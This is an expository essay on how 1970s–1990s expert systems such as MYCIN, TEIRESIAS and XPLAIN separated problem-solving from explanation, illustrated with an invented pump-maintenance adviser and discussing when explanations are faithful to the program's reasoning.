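# Separate solving and explaining components in expert systems: the designs and their limits

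## What it means to separate solving from explaining

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice on a specialised task, such as choosing an antibiotic or finding a fault in a machine. It applies knowledge that its builders took from human specialists and wrote down, often as if-then rules. Researchers at Stanford University began work on such programs in the 1960s, though the phrase "expert system" came into general use only around 1975, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. Companies widely adopted the technology in the 1980s.

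Most of these programs have a knowledge base, which holds the rules and general facts about the subject, and a separate inference engine, which applies the rules to the facts of a particular case to derive new facts. In the survey *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) counted this separation among the few principles on which researchers in the field widely agreed. The user, perhaps a doctor or an engineer, supplies the facts of the case, receives a recommendation and has to decide whether to act on it.

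In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe listed four functions of explanation in a program that advises physicians: it helps builders find errors, assures users that the reasoning is logical, persuades them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teaches them what they do not know. These functions can conflict. A builder looking for an error needs an exact account of what the program did, but an inexact account may be more persuasive to a user. Southwick warned that some explanations leave a user happy with a conclusion without giving him the information he would need to refute it. He proposed judging an explanation by how well it enables the user to act on a conclusion or refute it.

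From the 1970s on, many expert system builders divided the work between a solver, which produces the answer, and a communicator, which explains it to a person. Some papers call these the problem-solving component and the explanation module. Because the two are separate, the communicator's account can differ from what the solver did. How far it can differ depends on how the builders divided the work.

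### A pump adviser

A small invented program shows the difficulty. It uses three rules to advise maintenance staff on water pumps. The impeller in these rules is the rotating part that drives the water.

- Rule 1: if the outlet pressure is low and the motor current is high, then the impeller is obstructed.
- Rule 2: if the impeller is obstructed and the pump is older than five years, then replace the pump.
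- Rule 3: if the impeller is obstructed and the pump is five years old or younger, then clean the impeller.

The rules don't include the reason for the age limit. The company stocks spare parts for each pump for five years, and cleaning an impeller tends to use some up. The specialist who supplied the rules set the limit for this reason, but the builders recorded only the number.

A mechanic now consults the program about a seven-year-old pump. The inference engine works backwards from the goal, which is to find a recommendation:

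1. Rule 2 could supply a recommendation, but it requires an obstructed impeller, so the engine looks for a rule that can establish one.
2. Rule 1 can. The program prompts the mechanic for the outlet pressure (low) and the motor current (high), and records that the impeller is obstructed.
3. The program prompts for the age of the pump. Seven is more than five, so rule 2 applies, and the screen shows the advice to replace the pump.

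The trace is the stored record of these steps. The line of reasoning is the sequence of inferences by which the solver reached its answer, from pressure and current to an obstruction, and from the obstruction and the age to a replacement. The line of explanation is the sequence of inferences the mechanic sees. If the communicator only turns the trace into English, the two lines are the same. Wick (1994) pointed out in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* that they can differ once a separate process puts the explanation together. An explanation is faithful if it states what the solver used and how the solver used it, whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

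### Why builders wanted a split

One reason for the separation is that the form of knowledge that solves problems best may be hard for people to read. Southwick noted that most expert systems contain rules for internal bookkeeping or for speed, which appear in a printed trace although nobody needs them to follow the argument. The program can also divide up the knowledge differently from the way a person would. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues described a program that recommends security measures for computer systems. A person would see the central relation in that subject as having two terms, a defence and the kind of damage it prevents. The program's version had five: the defence, its location, the damage, the locations at which the defence prevents the damage, and any further damage that would cancel the defence. A sentence that includes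 all five is accurate but too complicated to be of much use to a reader.

The same thing can happen to the pump adviser. Suppose a programmer merges rule 1 into the other two rules to make the program faster. One new rule recommends replacement when pressure is low, current is high and the pump's age is above five. The other recommends cleaning when the readings are the same but the age is lower. The program gives the same advice as before in every case, but it no longer contains the word "obstructed", so a mechanic who reads the trace no longer learns what is wrong with the pump.

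The other motive is that users need information that the solver never uses. Southwick took an example from MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on bacterial infections. One of its rules withheld the antibiotic tetracycline from patients under seven because it discolours young children's teeth, but the program could apply the rule without that reason. In a similar case from Wallis and Shortliffe, MYCIN recommended carbenicillin together with a second antibiotic against serious *Pseudomonas* infections, but the rule behind the advice did not include the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other. Likewise, the mechanic using the pump adviser can see that the program compared seven with five, but he wants to know why the limit is five years.

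A solver's knowledge may be in a form that is awkward to explain, or it may lack the reason the user needs, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. If the knowledge is merely awkward, it may already contain everything the user needs, and a good translator could produce a faithful explanation from it. Rewording the trace cannot supply a missing reason, so somebody has to add it. This added material is communication knowledge, which is needed to explain a subject to someone but not to solve its problems.

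### What exactly the designs separate

Proposals to separate solving from explaining can sound alike but differ a good deal, because designers can separate at least three things: program modules, bodies of knowledge and processes of reasoning.

The mildest design only puts solving and explaining in separate modules. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues drew a rule-based program as a rule interpreter (their name for the inference engine), a set of rules and a data base, with an "explanation capability" attached. This capability read the same rules as the solver, along with a record of the steps taken in the consultation. They wrote that where the rules already show adequately why the program took an action, an explanation can consist of printing the rules in English. The pump adviser, for example, would print rule 2 with the pump's age filled in. This leaves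 little room for error, but Scott and colleagues wrote their knowledge of how the interpreter works into the explanation routines by hand, so if the interpreter later changed, the routines could still describe the old version.

A further step is to give the communicator its own body of knowledge, separate from the solver's rules. Barzilay and colleagues divided this knowledge in two. One part covers the subject as people discuss it, which in the pump case would include the store's five-year policy. The other covers how to communicate, for instance that a mechanic wants to hear about the impeller first and a manager about the cost. They also argued that the person who knows pumps is seldom the person who knows how to write for mechanics, so each should be able to work without having to do the other's job. Their design had no second reasoner, however. The expert system filled in the communicator's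 model of the case as it reasoned, and the communicator chose its words from that model.

The most radical designs separate the reasoning itself. In reconstructive explanation, a second problem-solving process works out the explanation. Wick and Thompson (1992) developed this approach in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, arguing that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add further information. For the pump adviser, such a communicator would receive the readings, the age and the answer "replace", then search its own knowledge of pumps for a path from the readings and age to that answer. Barzilay and colleagues objected that the communicator has to repeat much of the solver's reasoning. The bigger worry for a user is that the path it finds may not be the one the solver took.

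Readers can't tell which of these designs an author means from the mention of two components alone. For example, Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, mention proposals from the 1990s, some of them for machine learning, to split a program's task into a problem-solving component and a communication component, which could describe any of the three designs.

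### True, convincing and faithful

After the advice to replace his seven-year-old pump, the mechanic might read, "The impeller is obstructed and the pump is more than five years old." This explanation is faithful but not very convincing, because the age limit looks arbitrary.

A communicator with its own knowledge of pumps might give a better explanation, such as "A blocked impeller strains the bearings, and bearings of this age rarely last long after a cleaning." Suppose this is correct, and the mechanic, who knows about bearings, accepts the advice. The explanation is then true of pumps and convincing to the user, but it is a false account of the program, which contains nothing about bearings. Wick, following earlier work, distinguishes world explanations, such as an account of how the heart operates, from decision explanations, which give the steps taken to solve a problem. The sentence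 about bearings is a sound world explanation used as a decision explanation.

"The store no longer keeps parts for a pump this old" is a subtler case. It is the real reason for the rule, and the specialist who set the limit would give the same answer. But it describes the specialist's thinking, and the solver never consulted the store's inventory. An explanation can include both, kept separate, by saying that the program compared the pump's age with a limit of five years, and that the limit is five years because the store keeps parts for that long.

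Faithfulness does not guarantee truth about the world either. If the store starts to keep parts for ten years and nobody updates the rules, the program will keep condemning seven-year-old pumps, and a faithful explanation will accurately describe a bad rule. The builder needs that description to find the number that has to change. The sentence about the store may be more useful to the mechanic, who can walk over, see the parts on the shelf and overrule the advice. The sentence about bearings helps neither of them, because it would still sound right while the rule was wrong.

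Researchers have disagreed about how much of this matters. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed "fidelity" first. They argued that if people are to trust an explanation, it must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. (Machine-learning papers later used "fidelity" to mean the share of cases in which two models give the same output.) Moore and Paris listed naturalness and sensitivity to the user as further requirements, so they did not assume that a readable explanation was accurate. They concluded that the communicator must build its text directly from the knowledge the solver uses, because text that a programmer writes in advance will stop matching the program as the program changes. That rules out many of the designs that give the communicator its own store of knowledge.

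Southwick was more willing to accept explanations that are not strictly true. He observed that teachers tell children about centrifugal force, and that the explanation serves them well although a physicist would deny that any such force exists. Besold and Uckelman went further and made this part of their definition. They count a reason as a practical explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and enables the hearer to act in a more informed way. It need not be true, though it should at least approximate the truth. This is persuasive for a pupil who asks about the world, but weaker for a mechanic who asks about a program. The mechanic wants to know whether to rely on a particular piece of advice, and a story about something the program never considered does not help him decide. Besold and Uckelman also remark that people do not generally count after-the-fact rationalisations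 of their decisions as adequate explanations.

### The counterfactual test

Running the solver again can sometimes show whether an explanation is faithful, which a close reading cannot do. An explanation implies that certain changes to the case would change the answer and that others would not. In the counterfactual test, an evaluator changes a factor that the explanation cites, or one that it omits, and checks whether the solver's new result matches what the explanation implies.

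Suppose the mechanic fitted new bearings last month. If worn bearings were the reason for the advice, the program should now recommend cleaning. It still recommends replacement because it has no entry for bearings, so the sentence about bearings fails as an explanation. The same test reveals omissions. "Replace the pump because the impeller is obstructed" leaves out the pump's age. If the pump is four years old instead of seven, with the same obstruction, the program recommends cleaning.

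The error in the sentence about spare parts is harder to catch. For a four-year-old pump, the sentence implies cleaning, because the store still has the parts, and the program recommends cleaning. The two will agree at every other age too, however many ordinary cases are tested, as long as the store keeps to its policy of stocking parts according to a pump's age. The tester needs an exception to that policy, such as a seven-year-old pump for which the store happens to have kept a box of parts. In that case the explanation implies cleaning, but the program still recommends replacement.

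The what-if test requires running the solver itself on the changed case. Wick reported that participants in a 1993 workshop on explanation discussed what-if and why-not explanations, and concluded that for some classes of user, reconstructive techniques could supply them without access to the solver's method. But an answer produced that way is itself an explanation that needs checking.

Even then it can mislead in both directions. Suppose the pump adviser had a spare rule that infers an obstruction from heavy vibration and is tried only when rule 1 fails. For a pump that also vibrates heavily, an explanation that cites the high motor current is faithful, because the advice came from rule 1. But if the current is set to normal, the spare rule produces the same advice, and the explanation appears to fail.

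The merged version of the program has the opposite problem. The explanation "The program found an obstruction and then looked at the age" accurately describes the original three rules but not the merged ones, which never record an obstruction. Both versions give the same advice for every combination of pressure, current and age, so changing those inputs cannot show which version is running. A tester would have to alter an intermediate step inside the program, for instance by deleting the recorded obstruction before rule 2 applies and checking whether the recommendation disappears.

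## Explanations read from the solver's trace, 1972 to 1983

MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging command called RULE. Edward Shortliffe, one of the program's builders, had added it to display the rule MYCIN was working on, written in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the project's own book, recounts how the group realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify a question to the physician who had to answer it. The rule could do this because MYCIN asked for a fact only when some rule needed it. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, the only explanation a physician could get was the current rule in English, by typing RULE.

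In the same year Gorry, who had worked on a program for diagnosing kidney failure at M.I.T., argued that a program for experts must identify the steps in a deduction and the facts behind them, so that the expert can correct them. A single rule provides much less than that. Randall Davis, who had since joined the MYCIN project, replaced the RULE command with WHY and added HOW. By 1975 a physician could use the two commands to inspect the whole chain of rules.

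### The tree of goals and rules

MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it reasoned backwards from a goal, as the pump adviser does. Suppose the goal is to identify a bacterium grown from a patient's blood. The inference engine collects the rules that conclude something about identity and tries them. Their conditions depend on other attributes, such as the bacterium's shape, and each attribute whose value is unknown becomes a new goal. The engine determines that value by prompting the physician, trying further rules, or both.

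Most of the conclusions are uncertain, so each carries a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the rule's conditions support it (1 means definite). For example, if a bacterium is spherical and gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), Rule 9 gives "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

During a consultation, MYCIN builds a trace in the form of a tree. Each node represents a goal and lists the rules that the engine tried for it, recording whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. When a rule's condition raises a new goal, that goal's node goes below the node that lists the rule. In a fragment that Scott and colleagues print, the top goal is the identity of an organism. Rule 3 links it to the goal below, the organism's category, and Rule 37 links the category to whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN has no rule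 for determining that, so the engine prompts the physician.

WHY moves up this tree and HOW moves down it. The communicator can translate the rules into English because the builders composed every rule from a library of 60 primitive functions and gave each function a template with blanks for its arguments. Someone who adds a rule made of the same primitives does not have to write explanatory text for it, and the translation changes when the rule does. This largely avoids the problem that Moore and Paris saw in text written in advance.

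### An exchange about a hospital infection

After fourteen questions, MYCIN asks the physician whether the patient's illness is a hospital-acquired infection, and she types WHY. Because "why" can mean several things, the communicator first prints its interpretation of the question, "Why is it important to determine this?" It then moves one step up the goal tree and prints the higher goal, which is to determine the organism's category, and the rule that connects this goal to the question MYCIN asked.

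The communicator divides that rule's conditions into those MYCIN has already established and those still open. MYCIN has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning it can grow with or without oxygen. It has not yet established whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the patient did not, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. The explanation ends with the rule's number, 37.

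A second WHY moves up another step, and the physician learns that Rule 3 uses the category to determine the identity. She then types HOW followed by the number printed beside "facultative". The communicator goes down to that goal and prints that Rule 27 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When she asks HOW about the gram stain, the descent ends at once because she supplied that fact herself, and the communicator replies "You said so" with the number of the question.

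The pump adviser would handle these commands the same way. If the mechanic has entered a low outlet pressure and the program asks for the motor current, WHY displays the goal of finding out whether the impeller is obstructed, the established fact that the pressure is low, and the open condition of rule 1, that the current is high. A second WHY moves up to the recommendation and rule 2, whose two conditions are both still open. After the program advises replacing the pump, HOW traces that advice back to the conclusion that the impeller is obstructed, and from there to the two readings the mechanic entered. Neither command can give the reason for the five-year limit, because the tree has no node for it.

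MYCIN could also use its record of failed rules to explain why it had not reached a conclusion. Scott and colleagues wrote routines that answered questions typed in English, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns. When a user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the routine found that only Rule 33 could have concluded that the organism was streptococcus. The engine had never tried that rule because it required a spherical organism and this one was a rod. Unlike the reconstructed why-not answers discussed at Wick's workshop, this answer came from the solver's own record.

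### What TEIRESIAS added

Davis developed WHY and HOW further in TEIRESIAS, a program that worked alongside MYCIN and also helped specialists correct MYCIN's rules. The manuscript chapter *Explanation* (1980) sets out a general method. Builders choose the smallest operation that an explanation will mention, which for MYCIN was the use of a single rule, and alter the inference engine to record each one. They then choose a framework in which a user can understand the record, such as MYCIN's tree of goals, and write a program that uses that framework to interpret the record.

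The recipe works only when a replay of the program's actions makes a good explanation, which is not true of every program. The chapter's first example is a program that calculates the behaviour of an electrical network, where replaying the arithmetic would teach little physics. According to the chapter, a physician probably could not make sense of a diagnostic program that computed probabilities by Bayes' theorem either, whatever level of detail the builders chose.

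TEIRESIAS gave the user more control over the replay. HOW now covered rules that MYCIN had used, was using or might use later, but left out any future rule whose conditions were already false. Where MYCIN's stock English was vague, TEIRESIAS added the test the solver applied. For instance, "not known with certainty" meant some value had a certainty factor of at least 0.2 but less than 1.

Its most useful addition was for builders. In the chapter's example, MYCIN names two possible organisms for a patient, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and the expert replies that the second should not be there. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, which gave weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* because the organism was a gram-negative, facultative rod whose category was "not known". The expert uses HOW to find out why the category was not known. Two rules might have supplied it, and both had failed.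 One of them required a hospital-acquired infection, and this patient's infection was not hospital-acquired. The knowledge base had no rule for a patient who fell ill outside hospital, so the expert starts to write one. (Rule 37 from the earlier exchange would have covered the case. Davis had created the fault for the demonstration by deleting a rule.)

A plausible account of why *Pseudomonas* might infect this patient would have been useless at best here, because it would have supported the mistake. For this reason, *Explanation* puts accuracy above comprehensibility and ease of use. It acknowledges a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive or hard to justify to a layman.

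### How far the translation is faithful

The translation is faithful to the rules because the communicator works from the same code that the inference engine executes. If Rule 37 fired, the physician reads the conditions of Rule 37, not the general reasons a physician would have for suspecting that family of bacteria.

The guarantee is weaker for behaviour that does not come from the rules. MYCIN chose drugs partly by an optimisation that covered the likely organisms while limiting the number of drugs and their side effects. Much of this was LISP code, which TEIRESIAS could not explain. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from a special start-up procedure. They looked like any other question, but a user who typed WHY in response could uncover some perplexing operations. When HOW described what MYCIN would do next, the communicator had no record to read, so it used hand-written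 routines to predict the solver's behaviour. A change to the engine could leave these routines out of date.

Explanations could also be slightly wrong about facts that had been recorded. Suppose the physician enters blood as the site of a culture, and a rule later refers to a site that is normally sterile. If she types HOW, the reply is "You said so", although she said only that the site was blood. MYCIN had made the step from blood to sterile without a rule, so the tree contained no inference to print. TEIRESIAS's builders added a list of the sterile sites to the reply so that the user could see the step MYCIN had made.

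### What the rules leave out

Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules through a tutoring program called GUIDON. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, describes his surprise at how little the explanation facility could help a student. The people who wrote the rules had relied on knowledge they never recorded. Clancey sorted it into support, which justifies a rule; structure, which relates the concepts in the rules to one another; and strategy, which determines the order in which a problem solver considers things.

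#### Support

Clancey's version of the tetracycline rule reads, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule omits the reasoning behind it: the drug binds in growing bones, which permanently discolours the teeth, and physicians avoid drugs that cause undesirable changes in the body.

Clancey doubted that the specialist went through these steps and then left them out of the rule. When he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or they gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly hadn't been following those reasons consciously. The intermediate steps are the same for every child, so physicians don't need to go through them each time. An explanation that mentioned bones and teeth would therefore be true of tetracycline, but it wouldn't describe MYCIN's reasoning or, probably, an experienced physician's.

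A child might have a dangerous infection that tetracycline could cure, though the drug would stain the child's teeth. The physician can see that the age limit should be broken in this case only by knowing the reason for it. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* requires a program both to explain what it is doing and to justify doing it, and MYCIN's trace could supply only the explanation.

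Clancey found that adding the missing steps to the rules, so that the solver would use them and the trace would contain them, would often make the solver worse. Bacterial infections tend to follow a common course in which organisms enter the body, travel to a site, multiply there and cause symptoms. He wrote a program that restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in this course. For a rule that links alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the throat and mouth reach the lungs and leaves the patient susceptible to infection. This helps a student, but a physician usually can't observe the route the organisms took and often infers it from the diagnosis, so an engine that had to establish the route first would get stuck. Clancey's finding is one of the better arguments for giving the communicator its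 own body of knowledge.

#### Structure

According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the report version of Clancey's article, MYCIN's designers wanted a simple, uniform way to write rules that would be easy to modify. But this uniformity made all the conditions in a rule look alike, whatever their purpose.

One MYCIN rule requires that the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. The age condition keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, since its developers assumed that children are not. The English translation of the rule is exact but doesn't give this reason, so a student who reads it may well conclude that age affects the risk of meningitis.

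MYCIN's knowledge base lacked concepts as well as relations. Another rule concludes that three kinds of bacteria might be the cause when the white blood count is below 2.5. Physicians call this condition leukopenia and think of it as one way a patient's defences can be down, but MYCIN had no entry for it. The knowledge base also didn't include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Clancey later recalled that he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and wrote that it would have been more accurate to call them representations of what the physicians on the project knew.

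#### Strategy

MYCIN's question about steroids comes from Rule 543, which requires that the infection is meningitis, that only circumstantial evidence is available, that the meningitis is bacterial, and that the patient is receiving steroids. The engine checks these conditions in order. The rule's author put meningitis before bacterial meningitis to settle the broad category before the narrow one, but MYCIN had no record of this reason. When Clancey listed the goals in the order in which the engine settled them, he found a sensible plan that ran from "is there an infection?" through the type of infection to the particular bacteria. The communicator could not find this plan because the rule authors had built it into the order of the conditions.

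For any one goal, the engine tried the rules in numerical order, which reflected no such plan, only the order in which people had entered them. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543, though a physician might suspect a diagnostic purpose. A faithful answer to "why did you ask this first?" would have to cite those numbers, and any medical reason that a communicator gave instead would be invented.

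Davis had provided meta-rules, which set the order in which other rules are tried. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule has the engine try rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention another group of bacteria. The meta-rule does not record the principle behind this order either, which is to consider common causes first.

These gaps affect faithfulness differently. MYCIN never used the chemistry of tetracycline, so an explanation can omit it and still report everything the solver did. But the order of conditions and rules determined which questions the physician had to answer and when, so an account that lists the rules that fired but omits why the engine reached them in that order is incomplete. To fill these gaps, builders had to record more than the finished rules. NEOMYCIN, Clancey's reworking of MYCIN, made the strategy explicit, and XPLAIN recorded how its program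 was derived.

### What physicians asked for

Clancey approached the problem as a teacher. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, used a questionnaire to find out whether practising physicians cared about explanations. They sent it to people who had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing in August 1980, and 85 physicians returned it, 90% of those registered. They also sent it to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians, of whom 61 replied. The two groups returned 146 questionnaires in total, though *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* puts the number at 200.

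One part of the questionnaire listed 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do. Respondents rated each on a five-point scale from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians ranked first, with an average of 1.42. Portability and flexible access came next at 1.14, followed by showing that the system understands its own medical knowledge at 0.99. The statement that a system should never make an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45.

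The survey doesn't show that physicians valued explanation above accuracy. Its statements on accuracy set a standard of perfection, which no human consultant meets, and none was about being right most of the time. The sample was also local, and many of its members had chosen to attend a course on computers in medicine. Teach and Shortliffe cautioned that they could not generalise with certainty to physicians across the country, but they saw no reason to expect very different results from a national survey.

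More important, the survey measured stated demand for explanations, not their effect. Nobody had to accept or reject advice with and without an explanation, so the scores can't show whether explanations improve decisions or even increase use of the program. The statement also didn't specify what kind of explanation physicians wanted, so either a printed rule or a persuasive story about something the solver never considered would satisfy it. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", whereas accuracy came first in TEIRESIAS.

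### When selection becomes misreporting

Few users want to read a whole trace, so TEIRESIAS let them set the level of detail with a number. It treated each rule as a step of length −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor, so a definite rule (CF = 1) had length zero and weaker rules were longer. It scaled the distance from the current goal to the top of the tree to 10, so WHY 4 covered roughly four-tenths of the way in a single answer. An example in *Explanation* compresses three rules into the statement that MYCIN is checking whether an organism was present in significant numbers in order to determine which organisms the therapy should cover. If an answer was too brief, the user could restore the missing steps with the command EXPLAIN.

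The short answer is true, but the measure behind it is crude. The chapter concedes that the measure ignores what the user already knows. It could go badly wrong in the pump adviser, where all three rules are definite and every step therefore has length −log(1), which is zero. The measure would treat the five-year limit as containing no information, even though that is the step the mechanic finds puzzling.

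Weiner (1980), in *BLAH, a system which explains its reasoning*, went further than TEIRESIAS by modelling explanations on those people give one another in conversation. BLAH, which reasoned about income tax, left out what it assumed the user already knew and rearranged the rest to make it easier to follow. Weiner held that a system's credibility depends on whether the user can follow its reasoning, and a full trace in its original order is often hard to follow.

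An omission that is fair to one reader can mislead another. Suppose a communicator of this kind tells the mechanic, "Replace the pump, because it is seven years old." This is fair to him if he has just found the obstruction himself. His manager, who has not seen the pump, may conclude that the program recommends replacing every seven-year-old pump and order a dozen new ones. The program would not have recommended replacing a pump with normal readings, so the manager's version fails the counterfactual test.

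An explanation that gives reasons can list them in any order. "The pump is old and the impeller is obstructed" supports the advice equally well with the two facts reversed. But "the program checked the age and then looked for an obstruction" is false, because the program looked for the obstruction first. A selection from the trace becomes a misreport when it would lead readers to expect the wrong answer if the facts of the case changed, or to believe that the solver took a step it did not take.

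The person who prunes the trace can't always tell which omission will mislead the user. TEIRESIAS normally left failed rules out of its answers, since most users had no use for them, and showed them only to an expert looking for a fault. In the *Pseudomonas* case, an ordinary user would have read that the category of the organism was "not known". A physician would naturally conclude that the laboratory evidence was inconclusive, when the evidence was adequate and MYCIN lacked a rule to interpret it.

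## Explaining from a record of how the solver was built, 1979 to 1993

Better translation or more careful selection could improve the explanations drawn from MYCIN's trace, but neither could supply a reason that the trace didn't contain. Researchers at M.I.T. found the same limit in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud, which a researcher answered. One of them asked why the program recommended temporarily lowering the dose. The researcher replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

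In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) uses this exchange as an example of a question that the program's own explanation routines couldn't answer. The routines translated the code into English, which was enough to show a user how the program calculated a dose. They couldn't explain why surgery was a reason to lower the dose, because the programmer had left the medical justification out of the code.

Clancey had reached the same diagnosis with MYCIN. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* cites his observation that the knowledge in rule-based programs is often too "compiled", meaning that a rule contains the result of some reasoning but not the reasoning itself. The builder needs the reason to write the rule, but the solver can apply the rule without it, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The program therefore doesn't contain the reason,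 and no routine that reads the code or the trace can recover it. People don't always remember the reason either, as Clancey found when he asked physicians to justify the rules they followed.

### The calcium check in the old program

Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a toxic dose is not much larger than a useful one. A small region called the sino-atrial node normally sets the heart's pace. One danger of digitalis is that it increases automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over setting the pace. Several pacemakers operating at once can start a dangerous rhythm such as ventricular fibrillation. High blood calcium also increases automaticity, so a patient with high calcium should get less of the drug.

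In the old program, only a few lines of code reflected this knowledge. If the calcium level was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, the program set a reduction factor of 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons for reduction. Otherwise it set the factor to 1. If a user typed "why?" when prompted for the calcium level, the program answered that the top goal was to begin therapy, that one step in this was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Like MYCIN's WHY, this answer moves up a tree of goals, and it does not mention automaticity.

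The translated code also included steps used only for record keeping. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disorder, the explanation described the program adding the condition to one list, removing it from another, setting a factor to 0.67 and adding the condition to a third list. It did not make clear that the dose would go down.

A programmer could have attached a paragraph about automaticity to the calcium check. Swartout calls this canned text and objects that people can change the code and the text independently, so nothing keeps the two consistent. The programmer would also have to anticipate every question a user might ask.

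### How XPLAIN derives the check

Swartout instead had a program write the adviser and keep a record of how it did so. In his system, XPLAIN, this automatic programmer is called the writer, and it draws on two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains descriptive facts, such as what causes what, and corresponds roughly to a textbook. The domain principles contain methods for acting on those facts. For digitalis, the domain model includes the fact that high calcium increases automaticity, and a domain principle covers what to do about a finding that makes a drug more dangerous.

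In outline, the writer derives the calcium check as follows:

1. It starts from an abstract goal, to give digitalis, part of which is to anticipate toxic effects.
2. It finds a domain principle for anticipating them. If a finding increases a danger that the drug also increases, the adviser should check for the finding and reduce the dose when it is present.
3. It searches the domain model for findings that fit. High calcium fits, because both calcium and digitalis increase automaticity and so the risk of fibrillation. Low potassium fits for the same reason.
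4. It creates a check for each finding, and continues to refine the steps until they are code that the computer can run.

The writer stores these decisions in a refinement structure, a tree with the abstract goal at the top and the code at the bottom. When a physician asks why the adviser asks for the calcium level, XPLAIN's English generator finds the current step, moves up to the principle that produced it, and retrieves the facts that the writer matched to that principle. It can then explain that calcium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which can lead to fibrillation, so the adviser reduces the dose if calcium is high.

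The writer uses the causal steps before any consultation begins, which avoids the difficulty Clancey had when he considered adding such steps to MYCIN's rules. The finished adviser compares the patient's calcium level with a threshold and does not need to determine the automaticity of the patient's heart.

The explanation therefore covers two processes. "The dose is lower because calcium was 11" describes what the adviser did for this patient, and the part about automaticity describes what the writer did earlier, when it created the check. Both accounts can be faithful if the user can tell which is which. A textbook passage about automaticity might contain the same words, but the writer used this fact to produce the code.

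The causal facts support reducing the dose, but they don't show why the reduction should be exactly a quarter or why the threshold is 10. Unless the builders also record where those numbers came from, a physician who asks about the 0.75 is in the same position as the mechanic who asks about the five-year limit.

### Strategy and causes inside the solver

XPLAIN's record justifies the steps of a program, but MYCIN's explanations had also lacked the reason for the order of its questions. In NEOMYCIN, Clancey addressed this by writing the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical rules. The strategy consists of tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and metarules for carrying them out. These metarules are general, unlike Davis's meta-rule for pelvic abscesses, which mentioned particular bacteria. One metarule, roughly, directs the engine to pursue more specific forms of a hypothesis it is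 already considering. The engine fills in the diseases from the medical knowledge base, for instance by going from meningitis to bacterial meningitis.

The engine runs these metarules, so an explanation that cites them describes how the program chose its next question. The metarules don't include their own justification, however, so a student can learn that the program went from the general disease to the specific one, but not why this is a good way to diagnose.

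Another approach was to build causal links into the solver's rules. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype in which many rules connect a cause with its effect. Each concept has ratings for complexity and importance, and each rule has a rating for complexity. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program then mentions the concepts at both ends of a causal chain, plus any in between whose complexity is at the user's level or up to two points above it.

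Their example is a causal chain from hyperparathyroidism, an overactivity of the parathyroid glands, to kidney stones. A user at level 3 reads that hyperparathyroidism raises the calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user wants more detail, the program adds the breakdown of bone and the increase of calcium in the urine. High blood calcium has a complexity of 3, which would normally be too simple to include for a user at level 6. The program includes it because its importance is 8, and it keeps any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's level. This is better than the measure in TEIRESIAS, which did not account for what the user knew, but the builders had to assign every rating by hand.

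The prototype also shows how an explanation can depart from the line of reasoning even when the solver has causal rules. A diagnostic program often infers a cause from its effect. In one example, the solver concludes from bilirubin compounds in the fluid around a fetus that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The explanation instead goes from the breakdown of cells to the bilirubin, then lists other possible sources of bilirubin to show why the inference is uncertain. This is a good justification, but it cites the reverse of the rule the solver used. The builders stored the sentence on how bilirubin gets into the fluid as text with the rule, so it could go out of date like any other canned text.

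### What Explainable Expert Systems added

XPLAIN couldn't answer another kind of question from the 1979 trials. The digitalis program had prompted a user to say whether the patient's kidney function was stable, and the user didn't know whether abnormal but steady function counted as stable. To answer, the explaining component would need definitions of the program's terms.

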